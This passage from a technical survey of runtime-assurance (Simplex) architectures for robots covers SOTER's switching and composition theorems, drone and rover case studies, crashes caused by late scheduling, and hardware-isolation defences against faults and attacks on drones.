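In the wall example, suppose that Δ is 0.1 seconds and the recovery set is as large as P3 allows. The robot is 3.50 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second, so the safe controller takes over, and this time it brakes at once. After 0.1 seconds, the robot is 3.21 metres from the wall and has slowed to 2.8 metres per second. The switching distance at that speed is 3.16 metres, so the advanced controller gets control back. If it accelerates again, then after another 0.1 seconds the robot is 2.92 metres from the wall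 and moving at 3 metres per second, and the safe controller must take over again.

P3 therefore prevents the module from switching back immediately, but guarantees the advanced controller only one period in charge. A smaller recovery set reduces the switching. Hobbs and colleagues call a system *latched* if the backup controller stays in charge until a separate release condition holds, and *unlatched* if the advanced controller returns as soon as the system is back in a safe set. SOTER lets the programmer choose the gap between the condition for switching to the backup and the condition for switching back. The drone's battery module has a wide gap, since the backup takes over at about 20% charge in the earlier example and the advanced controller returns at 85%. The motion module has no gap, because Desai and colleagues set its recovery set to all the states from which the drone stays safe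 for 2Δ.

Desai and colleagues leave finding the best values of Δ and φ_safer to future work. For ULGEN, Yalcinkaya and colleagues suggest that programmers start with frequent decisions and a small region for the untrusted controller, then gradually make decisions less frequent and the region larger. This is a sensible way to look for better performance, but a robot may stay safe in a test even if the relaxed values violate P3.

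### What the theorem assumes about the world

The theorem is about a model, so it applies to a real robot only if the premises connecting the two hold. In the worst case above, the safe controller starts to brake at 3.4 metres per second with exactly the 2.89 metres it needs to stop. This leaves no margin for error, so a fault in any of the first four premises below can cause a collision.

- *The state estimate is accurate.* If the distance sensor reads 0.3 metres too far, the robot starts braking 2.59 metres from the wall and hits it at 1.1 metres per second. Desai and colleagues assume that the estimate is accurate within bounds, but their rule starts from a single state. To use the bounds, a programmer would have to test every state that is consistent with the reading. A robot that fails to see an obstacle at all has no useful bound on its error, a problem that a later section takes up.
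- *The model of the dynamics is correct.* If the floor is wet and the brakes manage only 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot hits the wall at 1.7 metres per second. The model must also describe the surroundings correctly. If the obstacle can move towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the version of the formula that Mitsch and colleagues proved for moving obstacles raises the switching distance from 3.53 to 5.43 metres. Engineers can use cautious values, such as the weakest braking they expect, but as Mitsch and colleagues note, a formal proof cannot show whether the model is realistic.
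- *The range of the advanced controller's outputs is known.* A clamp can limit the commands, but the limit must correspond to what the motors do. If full throttle actually produces 3 metres per second squared, the robot has 2.87 metres left when the safe controller starts to brake, and it needs 3.24.
- *Every node runs on time.* If the safe controller runs 0.1 seconds late, the robot has 2.54 metres left and again needs 3.24. Mitsch and colleagues observe that no robot is safe without some limit on its reaction time, because its controller might never run. SOTER's own simulations broke this premise, with results that a later section describes.
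- *The safe set captures the harm.* The theorem keeps the robot inside φ_safe, even if the programmer has left out something that matters. Mitsch and colleagues distinguish two standards for a robot among moving obstacles. Under *passive safety*, the robot must never be moving when a collision occurs, so it may stop in a place where an approaching vehicle can't avoid it. *Passive friendly safety* also requires the robot to leave the vehicle enough room to stop. A module can satisfy all five conditions for the weaker standard and still cause an accident that the stronger one would have prevented.

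## What happens when several protected modules run together?

The safety theorem covers one module at a time, but the patrol drone has three, and all three guarantees must hold at once.

Engineers could instead give the whole robot a single decision module. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes what that would require. If a robot has *n* pairs of controllers and either controller in each pair can be in charge, there are 2ⁿ combinations. The drone's three pairs give 8, and ten pairs would give 1,024. For each combination, engineers must use a model of the entire system to compute the states from which that combination can keep the robot safe forever. Replacing one safe controller means repeating this calculation for half of the combinations.

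### Dividing the drone's safety into parts

Desai and colleagues split the problem instead. They divide obstacle avoidance in two and treat the battery separately, which gives three properties:

- *Plan safety* (φ_plan): the planner's reference trajectory, the ideal path through its waypoints, never meets an obstacle.
- *Trajectory safety* (φ_mpr): between waypoints, the drone stays close to the reference trajectory and hits nothing.
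- *Battery safety* (φ_bat): the drone never runs out of charge in the air.

The whole drone is safe when φ_plan ∧ φ_mpr ∧ φ_bat holds, where ∧ means "and". Splitting safety this way lets engineers design each module without considering most of the robot. For example, plan safety depends only on lines on a map, so checking it needs no model of the motors.

The modules form a chain. The planner's module publishes a route, the battery module either forwards it or substitutes a landing route, and the motion module turns the result into motor commands. The landing route enters the chain after the planner's module, so φ_plan does not cover it. Engineers have to prove separately that the landing planner avoids obstacles.

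### The composition theorem

SOTER calls a set of modules *composable* if no two of them share a node or publish on the same topic. Modules may read any topic, including those that other modules publish on. Theorem 4.1 states that if every module in a composable set is well-formed and satisfies its own invariant, the whole system satisfies all the invariants.

The proof treats a module as the set of all histories it allows, where a history records the value of every topic over time. The whole system can only have histories that every module allows, so its set of histories is the intersection of the modules' sets. (*Pacti* (2023), which deals with contracts between components, defines composition in the same way.) Adding a module can only remove histories, so if the drone keeps some charge in every history that the battery module allows, it still does when other modules are added. The outputs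 must be disjoint because if two modules published on `Control`, one could overwrite the other's command and produce a history that the other module alone would never allow.

The argument works only if each module is already safe under any behavior the other modules might produce. In a remark at the end of their formal definitions, Desai and colleagues assume a "completely non-deterministic context", in which everything outside the module may publish any value at any time. They add that their results also hold in a more constrained environment. But when that environment consists of other modules, someone has to prove that those modules respect the constraint, and Theorem 4.1 does not include that step.

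The motion module can avoid collisions in an arbitrary environment. If a faulty planner sends it a waypoint inside a house, its safe controller can ignore the waypoint and keep clear of the walls. The drone then no longer follows the reference trajectory, so only the collision half of φ_mpr holds. The battery module cannot guarantee safety in an arbitrary environment because its safe controller publishes a route and does not drive the motors. If the motion module may do anything, it may climb when the route leads down, and then no landing route can ensure a safe landing.

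### A landing that the motion module forbids

Suppose the drone is above a house when its charge falls to 20.1%, the takeover level in the earlier battery example. The battery module replaces the patrol route with one that leads straight down. The motion module's map marks the roof as an obstacle, so the time-to-failure test returns true as the drone descends, and the module's safe controller moves the drone back up into the recovery set. The advanced motion controller then takes over again and follows the landing route down. This cycle repeats until the battery is empty and the drone falls.

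Both decision modules worked as designed, and the battery and motion modules publish on different topics. However, the battery module fails condition P2a, which requires its safe controller to keep the drone safe from every state in the safe set. That controller, the landing planner, can do this only if the motion module carries out the landing. The battery module was therefore never well-formed in an arbitrary environment, and Theorem 4.1 did not apply. Desai and colleagues' claim that it is well-formed holds only if the motion module always lands the drone on request, using no more charge than they budgeted. Giving the battery module direct control of the motors would not help, because both modules would then publish on `Control` and could not be composed.

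If the drone lacks the charge to reach open ground, a better switching rule could not rescue it at that point either. The drone is in the battery module's safe set because it has enough charge to descend, and in the motion module's safe set because it is clear of obstacles, but no sequence of commands can keep it in both. Even when each safe set is sound on its own, their overlap can include states from which the system must eventually leave one of them.

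The designer has to exclude those states in advance. If flying to the nearest open ground can take another 12% of a full charge, the battery module must take over at 32.1% instead of 20.1%. The motion module must also guarantee that it can make that flight using no more than that 12%.

Sometimes no early takeover is possible, for instance when unexpected turbulence drains a drone's battery, and the system has to give up one requirement. Many designs rank the requirements. In *SOTER on ROS* (2020), Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues ranked theirs by hand, with collision avoidance first and the battery last, so this drone would still fall. *Layering* is a more graded form of ranking. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) places one advanced controller over two fallback controllers with different guarantees, so that the car can use the weaker guarantee when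 it can't keep the stronger one. Hobbs and colleagues compare separate safety systems with an integrated one. An integrated system can trade off several threatened limits and find a better response than any separate system would, but its decision module is harder to verify.

Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, object that any ranking abandons the losing requirement entirely. Their example is a drone that carries a donated organ and must land when its charge drops below 10%. The patient could die if it lands at once. They would lower the threshold to 5%, or lower it only to 8% and slow the drone down. Their software uses optimisation to find the smallest relaxation that removes the conflict, within a limit the operator sets. In simulation, it resolved conflicts among four drone functions. In a SOTER module,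 however, the 20.1% threshold came from a worst-case calculation, so a drone that keeps flying below it has no proof that it can land.

*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a survey of automated control in telecommunications, lists among the open research questions what to do when two equally critical controllers conflict.

### When one switch must force another

The battery module can fail even over open ground. Its landing budget depends on how the drone flies, and nobody has bounded the charge that the advanced motion controller uses on the way down. The motion module switches to its safe controller only when a collision threatens, so the unverified advanced controller may fly the landing route. The budget is reliable only if the motion module switches at the same time as the battery module.

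Desai and colleagues leave *coordinated switching* between modules to future work because it complicates the architecture. SOTER's generated decision modules publish nothing, so one cannot detect through a topic that another has switched. Yalcinkaya and colleagues later gave ULGEN prioritised messages that programmers can use to coordinate switching.

### The Component-Based Simplex Architecture

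Phan and colleagues had already proposed coordinated switching in the design that combined Simplex with contracts. They argue that independent wrappers cannot ensure a system-wide property that depends on how components interact. In their design, each component has an *assume-guarantee contract*, which states what the component guarantees about its outputs if its assumptions about its inputs hold. The component's decision module switches to the safe controller when the advanced one might break the guarantee before the next decision. Simplex pairs can work in series, in parallel or nested, with one pair serving as the advanced controller of another.

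The contracts fit together by a simple rule. Write ⟨*p*⟩ *M* ⟨*q*⟩ for "if *p* holds when *M* begins an update, *M* ensures *q* until the update ends". If

⟨*p*⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*q*⟩ and ⟨true⟩ *M*₂ ⟨*p*⟩,

then *M*₁ and *M*₂ together ensure *q* without any assumption. In this rule *M*₂ must provide *p* unconditionally. Otherwise two components could each promise to behave only if the other did, and neither promise would be worth anything.

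#### The rover

Phan and colleagues tested the design on a simulated Quickbot, a small two-wheeled rover. It must visit a list of targets without a map, and it must never run out of power or hit an obstacle. A *Mission Planning* component chooses the next target, and a *Navigation* component steers towards it. Another component covers the wheel control and the rover's body.

When the battery runs low, Mission Planning's safe controller orders a return to the last power station the rover passed. Navigation's safe controller then drives back along the recorded path. Two contracts connect them:

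- Navigation guarantees that the rover never touches an obstacle. It also guarantees that, once Mission Planning has switched to its safe controller, the way back costs at most (1 + ε)*F*, where *F* is the energy spent since the station and ε allows for errors.
- Mission Planning assumes this limit on the cost of returning, and guarantees that the battery always holds enough energy to get back.

Mission Planning therefore switches when the battery level *B* satisfies

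*B* ≤ 2*E* + *E*₁₈₀ + (1 + ε)*F*.

*E* is the most energy the rover can use in one decision period. It counts twice because the rover may drive away for one more period and must then drive back over the same ground. *E*₁₈₀ is the energy needed to turn round. Deriving this condition required analysing Navigation's contract but not its code.

Navigation's advanced controller is not guaranteed to stay within the energy limit, so when Mission Planning switches, its decision module directly signals Navigation to force it to switch too. The two switch at the same instant because Mission Planning always runs before Navigation when both are due, an order that SOTER does not impose.

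The rover also avoids the conflict that trapped the drone above the roof. Its escape route is a path it has just driven without a collision, and the obstacles do not move, so saving energy never requires it to enter a forbidden area. On the way out, a nested Simplex pair inside Navigation's advanced controller stops the rover before it can hit anything.

#### What the proofs cover

Phan and colleagues proved by hand that the rover never runs out of power and never hits an obstacle. The proofs assume that the rover can stop and change speed instantly, that it starts at a power station, and that the obstacles are stationary, with known minimum edge lengths and angles. The energy proof also assumes that the wheels repeat their outward speeds on the way back, so that both directions use the same amount of energy.

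In the simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 of its 100 units of energy and reached the station with 0.07 left. Phan and colleagues present this as a sign that the switching condition wastes little. They had set ε to zero because the simulation contained no errors. If the return trip had used 0.25% more energy, the battery would have run out. A real rover would need a larger ε and would turn back sooner.

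They also outlined a proof that the rover can finish its mission by a deadline. Simplex normally can't guarantee that something will eventually happen, because the decision module checks only one period ahead. With a deadline, the module can let the advanced controllers continue as long as the safe ones could still visit the remaining targets in time from wherever the rover might be after the next period. The proof assumes the rover has a map and enough charge for the whole mission, so it does not cover a rover that must stop to recharge.

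### Comparing the proof burden

| | One decision module | SOTER | Component-based Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the parts | A safe region for each of 2ⁿ combinations | Five conditions for each of *n* modules, whatever the other modules do | A guarantee for each component, given its assumptions |
| Work on the whole | None beyond this | Confirm that no two modules share nodes or output topics | Show that other components guarantee every assumption, and that the safe controllers together keep the system safe |
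| How a conflict between safe controllers appears | As a state with no safe combination | As a module that fails P2a | As an assumption that no component can guarantee |
| Work after replacing a safe controller | Half the combinations | One module | One component, and its neighbours if its contract changes |

SOTER takes the least work to use when each module can protect its property alone, as the motion module can with collisions. Composing modules then involves little more than comparing topic names. Battery safety takes more work because the battery module acts only through the motion module. Engineers cannot prove that landing succeeds whatever the motion module does, so they must state what they need it to do and prove that it does so. This amounts to writing a contract, and SOTER's module declaration has no entry for one.

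To use contracts, someone must find guarantees that are strong enough for one component to rely on but weak enough for another to meet. Phan and colleagues left the question of how to choose them to future work. They also did not provide a programming language or compiler, and they wired the signal between their two decision modules by hand.

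## What did SOTER's experiments show, and why did protected drones still crash?

In SOTER's longest test, a simulated drone with all three protected modules crashed 34 times in 104 hours. Desai and colleagues found that each time, the decision module had switched to the safe controller, but the computer did not run it soon enough to prevent the crash.

### Tests of the separate modules

The drone was a 3DR Iris, a small quadcopter with the PX4 autopilot. Desai and colleagues simulated it in Gazebo, using a detailed model of the Iris and running PX4's own firmware in the loop. The obstacles were mapped and motionless, and there was no wind. They also flew a real drone and put videos online, but they didn't report how many takeovers or crashes occurred on hardware.

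To measure what protection costs, they timed the drone on a tour of four points:

| Controller | Average time | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced controller alone | 10 s | Can hit obstacles |
| Both, in an RTA module | 14 s | Protected |
| Safe controller alone | 24 s | Protected |

The protected drone was 4 seconds slower than the unprotected one and 10 seconds faster than the cautious one. If each controller kept the average pace of its own solo tour, the advanced controller flew roughly 71% of the distance and was in control for about half of the time.

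On a longer surveillance flight, the safe controller took over at two places and pushed the drone away from an obstacle. At a third place, the drone strayed from its planned route but was not in danger, and the advanced controller stayed in control. The module prevented collisions without forcing the drone to follow its route closely.

Desai and colleagues show one mission for the battery module, in which the charge fell below the takeover level and the drone landed. This module's decision period is longer than the motion module's because charge changes more slowly than position.

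For the planner, the SOTER team used an outside library's implementation of RRT\*, an algorithm that searches for a route by growing a tree of random paths. They inserted bugs so that some routes ran through obstacles, then wrapped the planner in a runtime assurance (RTA) module. The paper does not report how many faulty routes the planner produced or how many the module stopped, so this test shows that a programmer can wrap a third-party planner but not how reliable the result is.

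### The 104-hour stress test

In the stress test, the drone flew to one randomly chosen surveillance point after another in the simulated city. It covered about 1,505 kilometres at an average of 4 metres per second.

| Event | Count | Per hour | Per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover that averted a potential failure | 109 | 1.05 | 0.072 |
| Crash | 34 | 0.33 | 0.023 |

The drone therefore crashed about once every 3 hours, or once every 44 kilometres. The advanced controller was in control more than 96% of the time, compared with roughly half on the four-point tour. The safe controller took over only about once an hour in the stress test, whereas it took over several times on a single tour lasting seconds. Most of the random routes may have kept well away from obstacles, or the count may leave out brief takeovers. Either way, the 96% figure would not apply to a drone that works close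 to walls.

The test cannot show how many crashes SOTER prevented, because Desai and colleagues report no run of the same missions without protection. The 109 takeovers cannot all be counted as prevented crashes, because the decision module switches when at least one sequence of commands could cause a collision, and the advanced controller might have chosen a harmless one.

Desai and colleagues also do not say whether the 109 takeovers include the 34 crashes. They describe the 109 as cases in which the safe controller avoided a potential failure, which suggests the crashes are separate. If so, there were 143 takeovers, and 24% failed. If the 109 include the crashes, 31% failed.

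Desai and colleagues attribute none of the crashes to a wrong decision about when to switch. This is modest evidence that the switching rule works, but the simulation made several of the theorem's other premises easy to satisfy. For example, it had no wind or moving obstacles, so the model of the surroundings was unlikely to be wrong.

### Why the safe controller ran late

The crashes do not contradict the safety theorem. Condition P1a requires the safe controller to run at least once per decision period, and the proof uses this when control passes from the advanced controller to the safe one. In the stress test, the program specified this schedule, but the computer did not always run the safe controller that often.

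Desai and colleagues started each node with a timer from an ordinary operating system. When the timer fires, the node waits with other programs until the scheduler, the part of the operating system that allocates processor time, gives it a turn. An ordinary scheduler is designed to share processor time fairly and keep the processors busy, but it does not guarantee that a program will run within a particular time.

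Until the safe controller runs, the drone can keep following the advanced controller's last command, which may be taking it towards a wall.

The framework tolerates some delay. In a sample declaration, Desai and colleagues give the safe controller a period of 60 milliseconds and the decision module a period of 150. When the decision module switches, the invariant guarantees that the drone will stay safe for another 150 milliseconds whatever the commands. A safe controller on schedule runs within 60 milliseconds, so it could be 90 milliseconds late without causing a crash. If the stress test used similar periods, the delays that caused the crashes were longer than 90 milliseconds. Delays that long would more likely come from an overloaded computer than from slightly inaccurate timers. The simulator and the autopilot firmware may have competed with SOTER's nodes for the same processors, but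 the paper does not describe the load.

Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes. They did not repeat the test on one.

### Giving the safe controller priority

A real-time operating system lets engineers calculate the longest time a program can wait. In a common scheme, each program has a fixed priority, and the processor always runs the ready program with the highest priority, interrupting a lower-priority program if necessary.

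Suppose the decision module has the highest priority and needs at most 5 milliseconds of processor time, and the safe controller has the next highest and needs at most 10. In the worst case, both come due at the same instant, so the safe controller waits 5 milliseconds, runs for 10 and publishes its command 15 milliseconds after it came due. A lower-priority planner might need half a second, but it cannot delay the safe controller because the system interrupts it. The calculation requires time limits only for the trusted programs, just as the safety proof requires no analysis of the advanced controller's code. SOTER's model assumes that computation takes no time, so engineers also have to allow for the 15-millisecond delay in the safety margin.

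Work on a real drone showed that priorities alone are not enough on a chip with several processor cores. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2018) describes a quadcopter with a Simplex design, built on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small four-core computer. The safety controller ran at high priority on a version of Linux modified for real-time work. The advanced controller ran in a *container*, which limits the resources a group of programs can use, and this container could use only one core.

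They then simulated an attack from inside the container while the drone hovered. The attacking program only read or wrote a large array in memory. It could not run on the other three cores, but all four cores share one connection to memory. The drone began to drift as soon as the attack started and crashed shortly afterwards. The attacking program was the only one in the container, so the crash happened without any bad command from the advanced controller.

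Chen and colleagues repeated the attack with MemGuard, an addition to the Linux kernel that limits how many memory accesses each core can make in a set period. When a core reaches its limit, MemGuard blocks its access until the next period begins. This time the drone wobbled briefly and recovered.

In another test, a program flooded the network port through which the safe side received motor commands. The drone flew in widening circles until its tilt error passed a limit. A monitor then closed the connection and switched to the safety controller, which steadied the drone. The monitor also made the switch when Chen and colleagues shut down the advanced controller in flight, because it treats a long gap in that controller's output as a failure.

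These tests show that the timing protections can work on a real drone, but not that the drone is safe in general. The monitor reacts only to a large tilt error instead of calculating what could happen next. The safety controller was also PX4, the autopilot that Desai and colleagues treat as untrusted. Chen and colleagues used Linux only to demonstrate the idea, and they recommend a verified operating system for the safe side.

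### Moving the safe side to its own hardware

Even perfect scheduling cannot protect a robot if the operating system crashes. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that a Simplex system is safe only if the safe controller and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle. The original Simplex design protects the robot from faults in the advanced controller, but an operating system fault can stop all three programs together.

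The *System-Level Simplex Architecture* removes this shared dependence by running the safe controller and the decision module on separate hardware. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009), in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, designed it to survive faults in the operating system, the *middleware* (the software through which programs communicate) and the microprocessor. The advanced controller runs on an ordinary processor, and the other two components run on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. Its circuits need no operating system and do not compete with other programs for processor time.

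A later design from the same research group shows how the parts fit together. Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012), in *S3A*, balanced a pendulum on a moving cart, with the advanced controller on a desktop computer and the safe side on an FPGA. In each control cycle:

1. The FPGA reads the sensors and copies the readings to memory that the computer can access.
2. The advanced controller reads them, calculates a command and writes it to the same memory.
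3. The safe controller calculates its own command on the FPGA.
4. The decision module checks the state of the pendulum and chooses one of the two commands.
5. The FPGA sends the chosen command to the motor.

The computer has no direct connection to the motor. If its operating system freezes, no new command arrives in step 2, but the other steps continue and the FPGA can use the safe controller's command.

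Bak and colleagues injected faults into the controller software and operating system of a similar pendulum and report that the design withstood them. They also applied the design to a cardiac pacemaker. Engineers still have to verify the circuits, which can contain design errors too. Bak (2009) did this in an industrial case study, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, by checking the decision logic with a model checker and then generating the hardware description from the verified version.

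### Two operating systems on one chip

Separate hardware adds weight, takes up space and uses power, all of which are limited on a small robot. One compromise is a *hypervisor*, a small program that runs directly on the hardware and divides one computer into several *virtual machines*, each with its own operating system. If one operating system crashes, the others keep running, but they all still depend on the hypervisor and the chip.

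Nesti and colleagues used a hypervisor called CLARE to build Simplex systems for neural networks. The network runs in a "rich" virtual machine under Linux, where the usual machine-learning software is available, and the safe controller and decision module run in a "safe" virtual machine. CLARE assigns processor cores and devices to each virtual machine. It can also partition the cache and reserve memory bandwidth, which addresses the kind of interference that crashed Chen and colleagues' drone.

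#### The pendulum

One of the two test systems was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor balances upright at the end of a rotating arm. The rod falls quickly, so there is little time to correct errors. The safe side ran a real-time operating system on one core. It checked the pendulum's state every 2 milliseconds and sent the motor a command every 4. The rich side had three cores.

Nesti and colleagues pushed the rod hard enough that the neural network began to lose control. The decision module switched to the safe controller, which brought the rod back to a stable position, and then returned control to the network.

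They also measured how long the network's answer took to come back to the safe side, in 10,000 samples. The fastest took 0.29 milliseconds and the slowest 3.98, just inside the 4-millisecond control period. The slowest time measured is not a proven limit, so another answer might miss the deadline. This would not repeat SOTER's failure, because the decision module checks whether a fresh answer has arrived and can use the safe controller if not. A late answer then reduces performance but does not delay the trusted code.

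The switching rule for Nesti and colleagues' pendulum was weaker than SOTER's. The decision module reacted only after the pendulum had left the region from which recovery was certain, rather than predicting that it might leave. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting at least one step ahead. They left the prediction out to save computing time, because their estimate of the region was cautious and the problem never occurred in their tests. Their pendulum was better protected against late computation than SOTER's drone, but it lacked SOTER's proof that the switch comes early enough.

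#### The rover

Their other system was a Scout Mini, a four-wheeled rover that drove a 20-metre course through the corridors of their laboratory. A neural network steered it using distances from a lidar, which measures them with laser pulses. The safe side read the lidar, controlled the motors and ran every 100 milliseconds, as often as the lidar delivered data.

The safe controller limited the rover's speed according to the distance to the nearest wall or obstacle. It allowed at most 1.5 metres per second in an outer zone and 1 in a middle zone. In the innermost zone it stopped the rover, and a person had to confirm before the network could drive again. Nesti and colleagues tested this in three ways:

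- They commanded the rover to drive at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second. It stopped without a collision.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The safe side ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond period.
- They simulated an attack by doubling the speed that the network requested. The rover weaved more than usual, but the safe controller limited its speed near the walls and it completed the course.

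Nesti and colleagues chose the zone sizes by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor, which made braking hard to model. They made the side zones smaller than the front one because the corridor was only about 2 metres wide. They argued that the smaller zones were enough because the network's speed commands never exceeded 1 metre per second, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover hit nothing in the reported run, but the full-speed test covered only walls and obstacles ahead of it.

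More than 99% of 10,000 communication round trips between the two sides took 10 microseconds or less. The safe side finished its work within 100 milliseconds in all 3,000 measured cycles. It ran a stripped-down Linux with ROS 2, the successor to ROS, because the lidar and the motors needed existing drivers. The hypervisor kept the neural network from taking the safe side's processor time, but within the safe side an ordinary scheduler again allocated that time. The measurements suggest that a missed deadline is unlikely, but they don't rule one out.

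The design also took considerable effort. Each sensor and port had to belong to one side, so Nesti and colleagues divided the rover's two network ports and two USB ports between the two sides. The safe side needed two of the processor's cores, which left fewer for the network. ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly, and the link between the two sides needed several rounds of work.

### What isolation protects from an attacker

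SOTER's theorem holds even if an attacker chooses the advanced controller's commands from the assumed range. However, the theorem assumes that the advanced controller can affect the rest of the system only by publishing commands. It does not apply if the advanced controller's code can write to the safe controller's memory or use up the processor's time.

The shared table that switches controllers on and off is a possible weak point. Desai and colleagues describe no barrier that would stop a compromised controller from changing the table and switching its own output back on. They designed SOTER to protect against faulty controllers, and an ordinary memory bug could in principle change the table just as an attack could.

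If the safe side is isolated, its decision module can reject bad commands even from an attacker who controls the advanced controller and its entire operating system. The safe side must also control the sensors and motors. Otherwise the attacker could send it false readings or drive the motors directly. Mohan and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Nesti and colleagues all follow this rule. When the safe side depends on a reading, they give the advanced controller only a copy of it. Nesti and colleagues leave the rover's camera on the untrusted side because no safety decision uses it.

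Mohan and colleagues added a way to detect an intruder before the pendulum moves dangerously. Their control program was so simple that its running time normally varied by only about 0.6 microseconds. The FPGA timed each run and switched to the safe controller if it was too long or too short. They imitated an attack by inserting extra arithmetic into the program. They expected engineers to update such systems rarely and never remotely. The method suits a small, fixed program much better than a neural network, because the response times that Nesti and colleagues measured varied by more than 3 milliseconds, several thousand times as much.

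Many ARM chips have a feature called TrustZone, which isolates a secure part of the processor from a normal part. Habeeb, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ringmaster*, report that deployed robots and vehicles seem to use features like this mainly for encryption and for checking software at start-up. They found few real examples in which the secure part keeps a time-critical program running. They attribute this to a trade-off in earlier designs. Some designs gave protected programs access to Linux's files and network but let Linux decide when the programs ran, so an attacker who controlled Linux could delay or stop them. Others guaranteed the programs processor time but offered them almost no services.

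In Ringmaster, a small trusted kernel schedules both the protected programs and Linux, and it can interrupt Linux at any time. To use the network, a protected program places a request in a queue shared with Linux and continues without waiting for the answer. On the test drone, the program that directs the autopilot runs on the protected side and has its own serial connection to the autopilot. If a compromised Linux cuts off the network, the program loses contact with the operator but can still direct the drone safely. Habeeb and colleagues measured data throughput at most 3% lower than that of unprotected programs. Their guarantee excludes attacks that overload the shared memory connection, so a Ringmaster drone would also need a complementary method such as MemGuard.

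Messages that cross the isolation boundary can still do harm. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor et al., 2025) describes attacks that use only valid commands. In ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, researchers could open a drone's parachute while it was climbing, although the documentation forbids this. In PX4, a command can raise the drone's maximum pitch rate from the default of 220 degrees per second to as much as 1,800. When two other settings were high, a rate of 221 was enough to cause a crash.

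Amorim and colleagues therefore combined isolation with a monitor that checks each command against rules about its values and timing. They separated the network software from the flight software using seL4, a small operating-system kernel mathematically proven to keep programs apart. This isolation prevents an attacker who has taken over the drone's operating system from sending commands around the monitor. The monitor is still needed because a harmful but valid command would otherwise pass through the permitted channel. They implemented this design for simulated PX4 and ArduPilot drones.

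A SOTER module would need a similar restriction. Its time-to-failure test covers every motor command the advanced controller can issue, but uses a fixed model of how the drone responds. If the advanced controller can also change the autopilot's settings, the drone may not respond as modeled, and the test may return false when a crash is already unavoidable. Engineers must either block such changes at the boundary or include them in the test's worst case.

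## What did later programming frameworks change?

The first successor to SOTER kept its protected modules but replaced the test for when to switch. ULGEN then redesigned the modules, and other groups added monitors to existing ROS programs without creating a new language.

### SOTER on ROS

Shivakumar and colleagues rebuilt SOTER so that one robot program could run on different robot platforms. A task planner assigns destinations. Each robot has a motion planner, which turns a destination into waypoints, and a plan executor, which drives the robot through them. All of these are state machines written in the language P, each with its own queue of incoming messages. The controllers and monitors are C++ functions in a separate library, so a programmer can replace a controller by linking a different function.

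SOTER's compiler generated the decision module, but in this later framework the programmer writes it as another P state machine. The plan executor queries that machine at each step of the plan.

In the first example, a simulated drone explores a five-by-five grid enclosed by walls. Its motion planner has no information about the walls, so it places some waypoints very close to them. The decision module checks the next Δ waypoints, where Δ is now a count instead of a time. If any of them is too close to a wall, the safe controller flies the drone back to the middle. The drone stayed further from the walls with Δ = 2 than with Δ = 1.

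SOTER's safety theorem does not cover this rule. The theorem requires checking whether any sequence of commands could take the drone out of the safe set within two decision periods, but a list of waypoints shows only where the plan leads. If the advanced controller overshoots, as the stock PX4 controller did in Desai and colleagues' experiment, the drone can hit a wall even though every waypoint is clear. The original SOTER drone had a separate motion module to prevent such a crash. The 2020 example has no protected layer below the plan executor.

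A programmer could restore the guarantee by proving that the drone always stays within a distance ε of the straight line between waypoints. The decision module would then have to check that the whole line, not just its endpoints, is more than ε from the walls. But the advanced controller is unverified, so enforcing this bound would require a separate monitor and safe controller.

The second example has two small wheeled robots that visit random points on a grid with fixed obstacles. Three monitors share one decision module:

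- *Collision avoidance* makes one robot wait when both are heading for the same destination.
- *Geo-fencing* skips to the next destination when the plan would take a robot off the grid.
- *Battery safety* sends a robot to its charging station when it has too little charge for the next Δ waypoints.

As Shivakumar and colleagues describe it, the battery test does not account for the trip to the charger. With Δ = 2, a robot that has enough charge for three more waypoints passes the test, even if the charger is five waypoints away. Phan and colleagues avoided this mistake by including the energy for the return journey in their rover's switching condition.

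The examples from Shivakumar and colleagues show that programmers can build such a system on ROS. The team published videos of the monitors working, but did not report the number of runs, takeovers or failures.

### How a ULGEN module works

Yalcinkaya and colleagues designed ULGEN to remove several restrictions of SOTER. A SOTER module has exactly two controllers, runs on a fixed schedule and cannot give one message priority over another. ULGEN extends P with modules that can have any number of controllers and run either on a schedule or in response to messages.

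Their main example is a two-wheeled robot that patrols a series of waypoints and must never run out of power. Two of its modules show the difference:

| | Motion planner | Plan executor |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | When a request for a route arrives | Every 16 milliseconds |
| Advanced controller | A planner from an outside library | A fast motion controller |
| Safe controller | A certified planner, possibly with longer routes | A cautious motion controller |
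| When it chooses a controller | Before every run | After 10 runs of the advanced controller or 50 of the safe one |

The motion planner is *event-driven*, so it runs only when a request arrives. The plan executor is *time-driven*. It chooses between controllers again after the advanced controller has run for 0.16 seconds or the safe one for 0.8 seconds. ULGEN calls the number of runs between choices the *decision frequency*, although a higher number means less frequent decisions.

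Each controller has a *region*, the set of states in which the decision module may select it. A designer could, for example, write different controllers for different weather. The regions must not overlap. Together they form the module's *operating region*, which corresponds to SOTER's safe set.

#### Priorities and monitors

ULGEN messages have priorities. An ordinary route request has priority 1, while a request for a route to the charger has priority 10, so the motion planner handles the charger request first. A message can also switch a machine to a different module. When the battery runs low, the plan executor moves to the `LowBatteryRun` state, whose module restricts the advanced controller more tightly.

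This provides a way to coordinate switches, which SOTER lacked. But an urgent message only moves ahead of other waiting messages and cannot interrupt a controller that is already running. `LowBatteryRun` also doesn't exclude the advanced controller, so someone still has to bound the energy that controller can use on the way to the charger.

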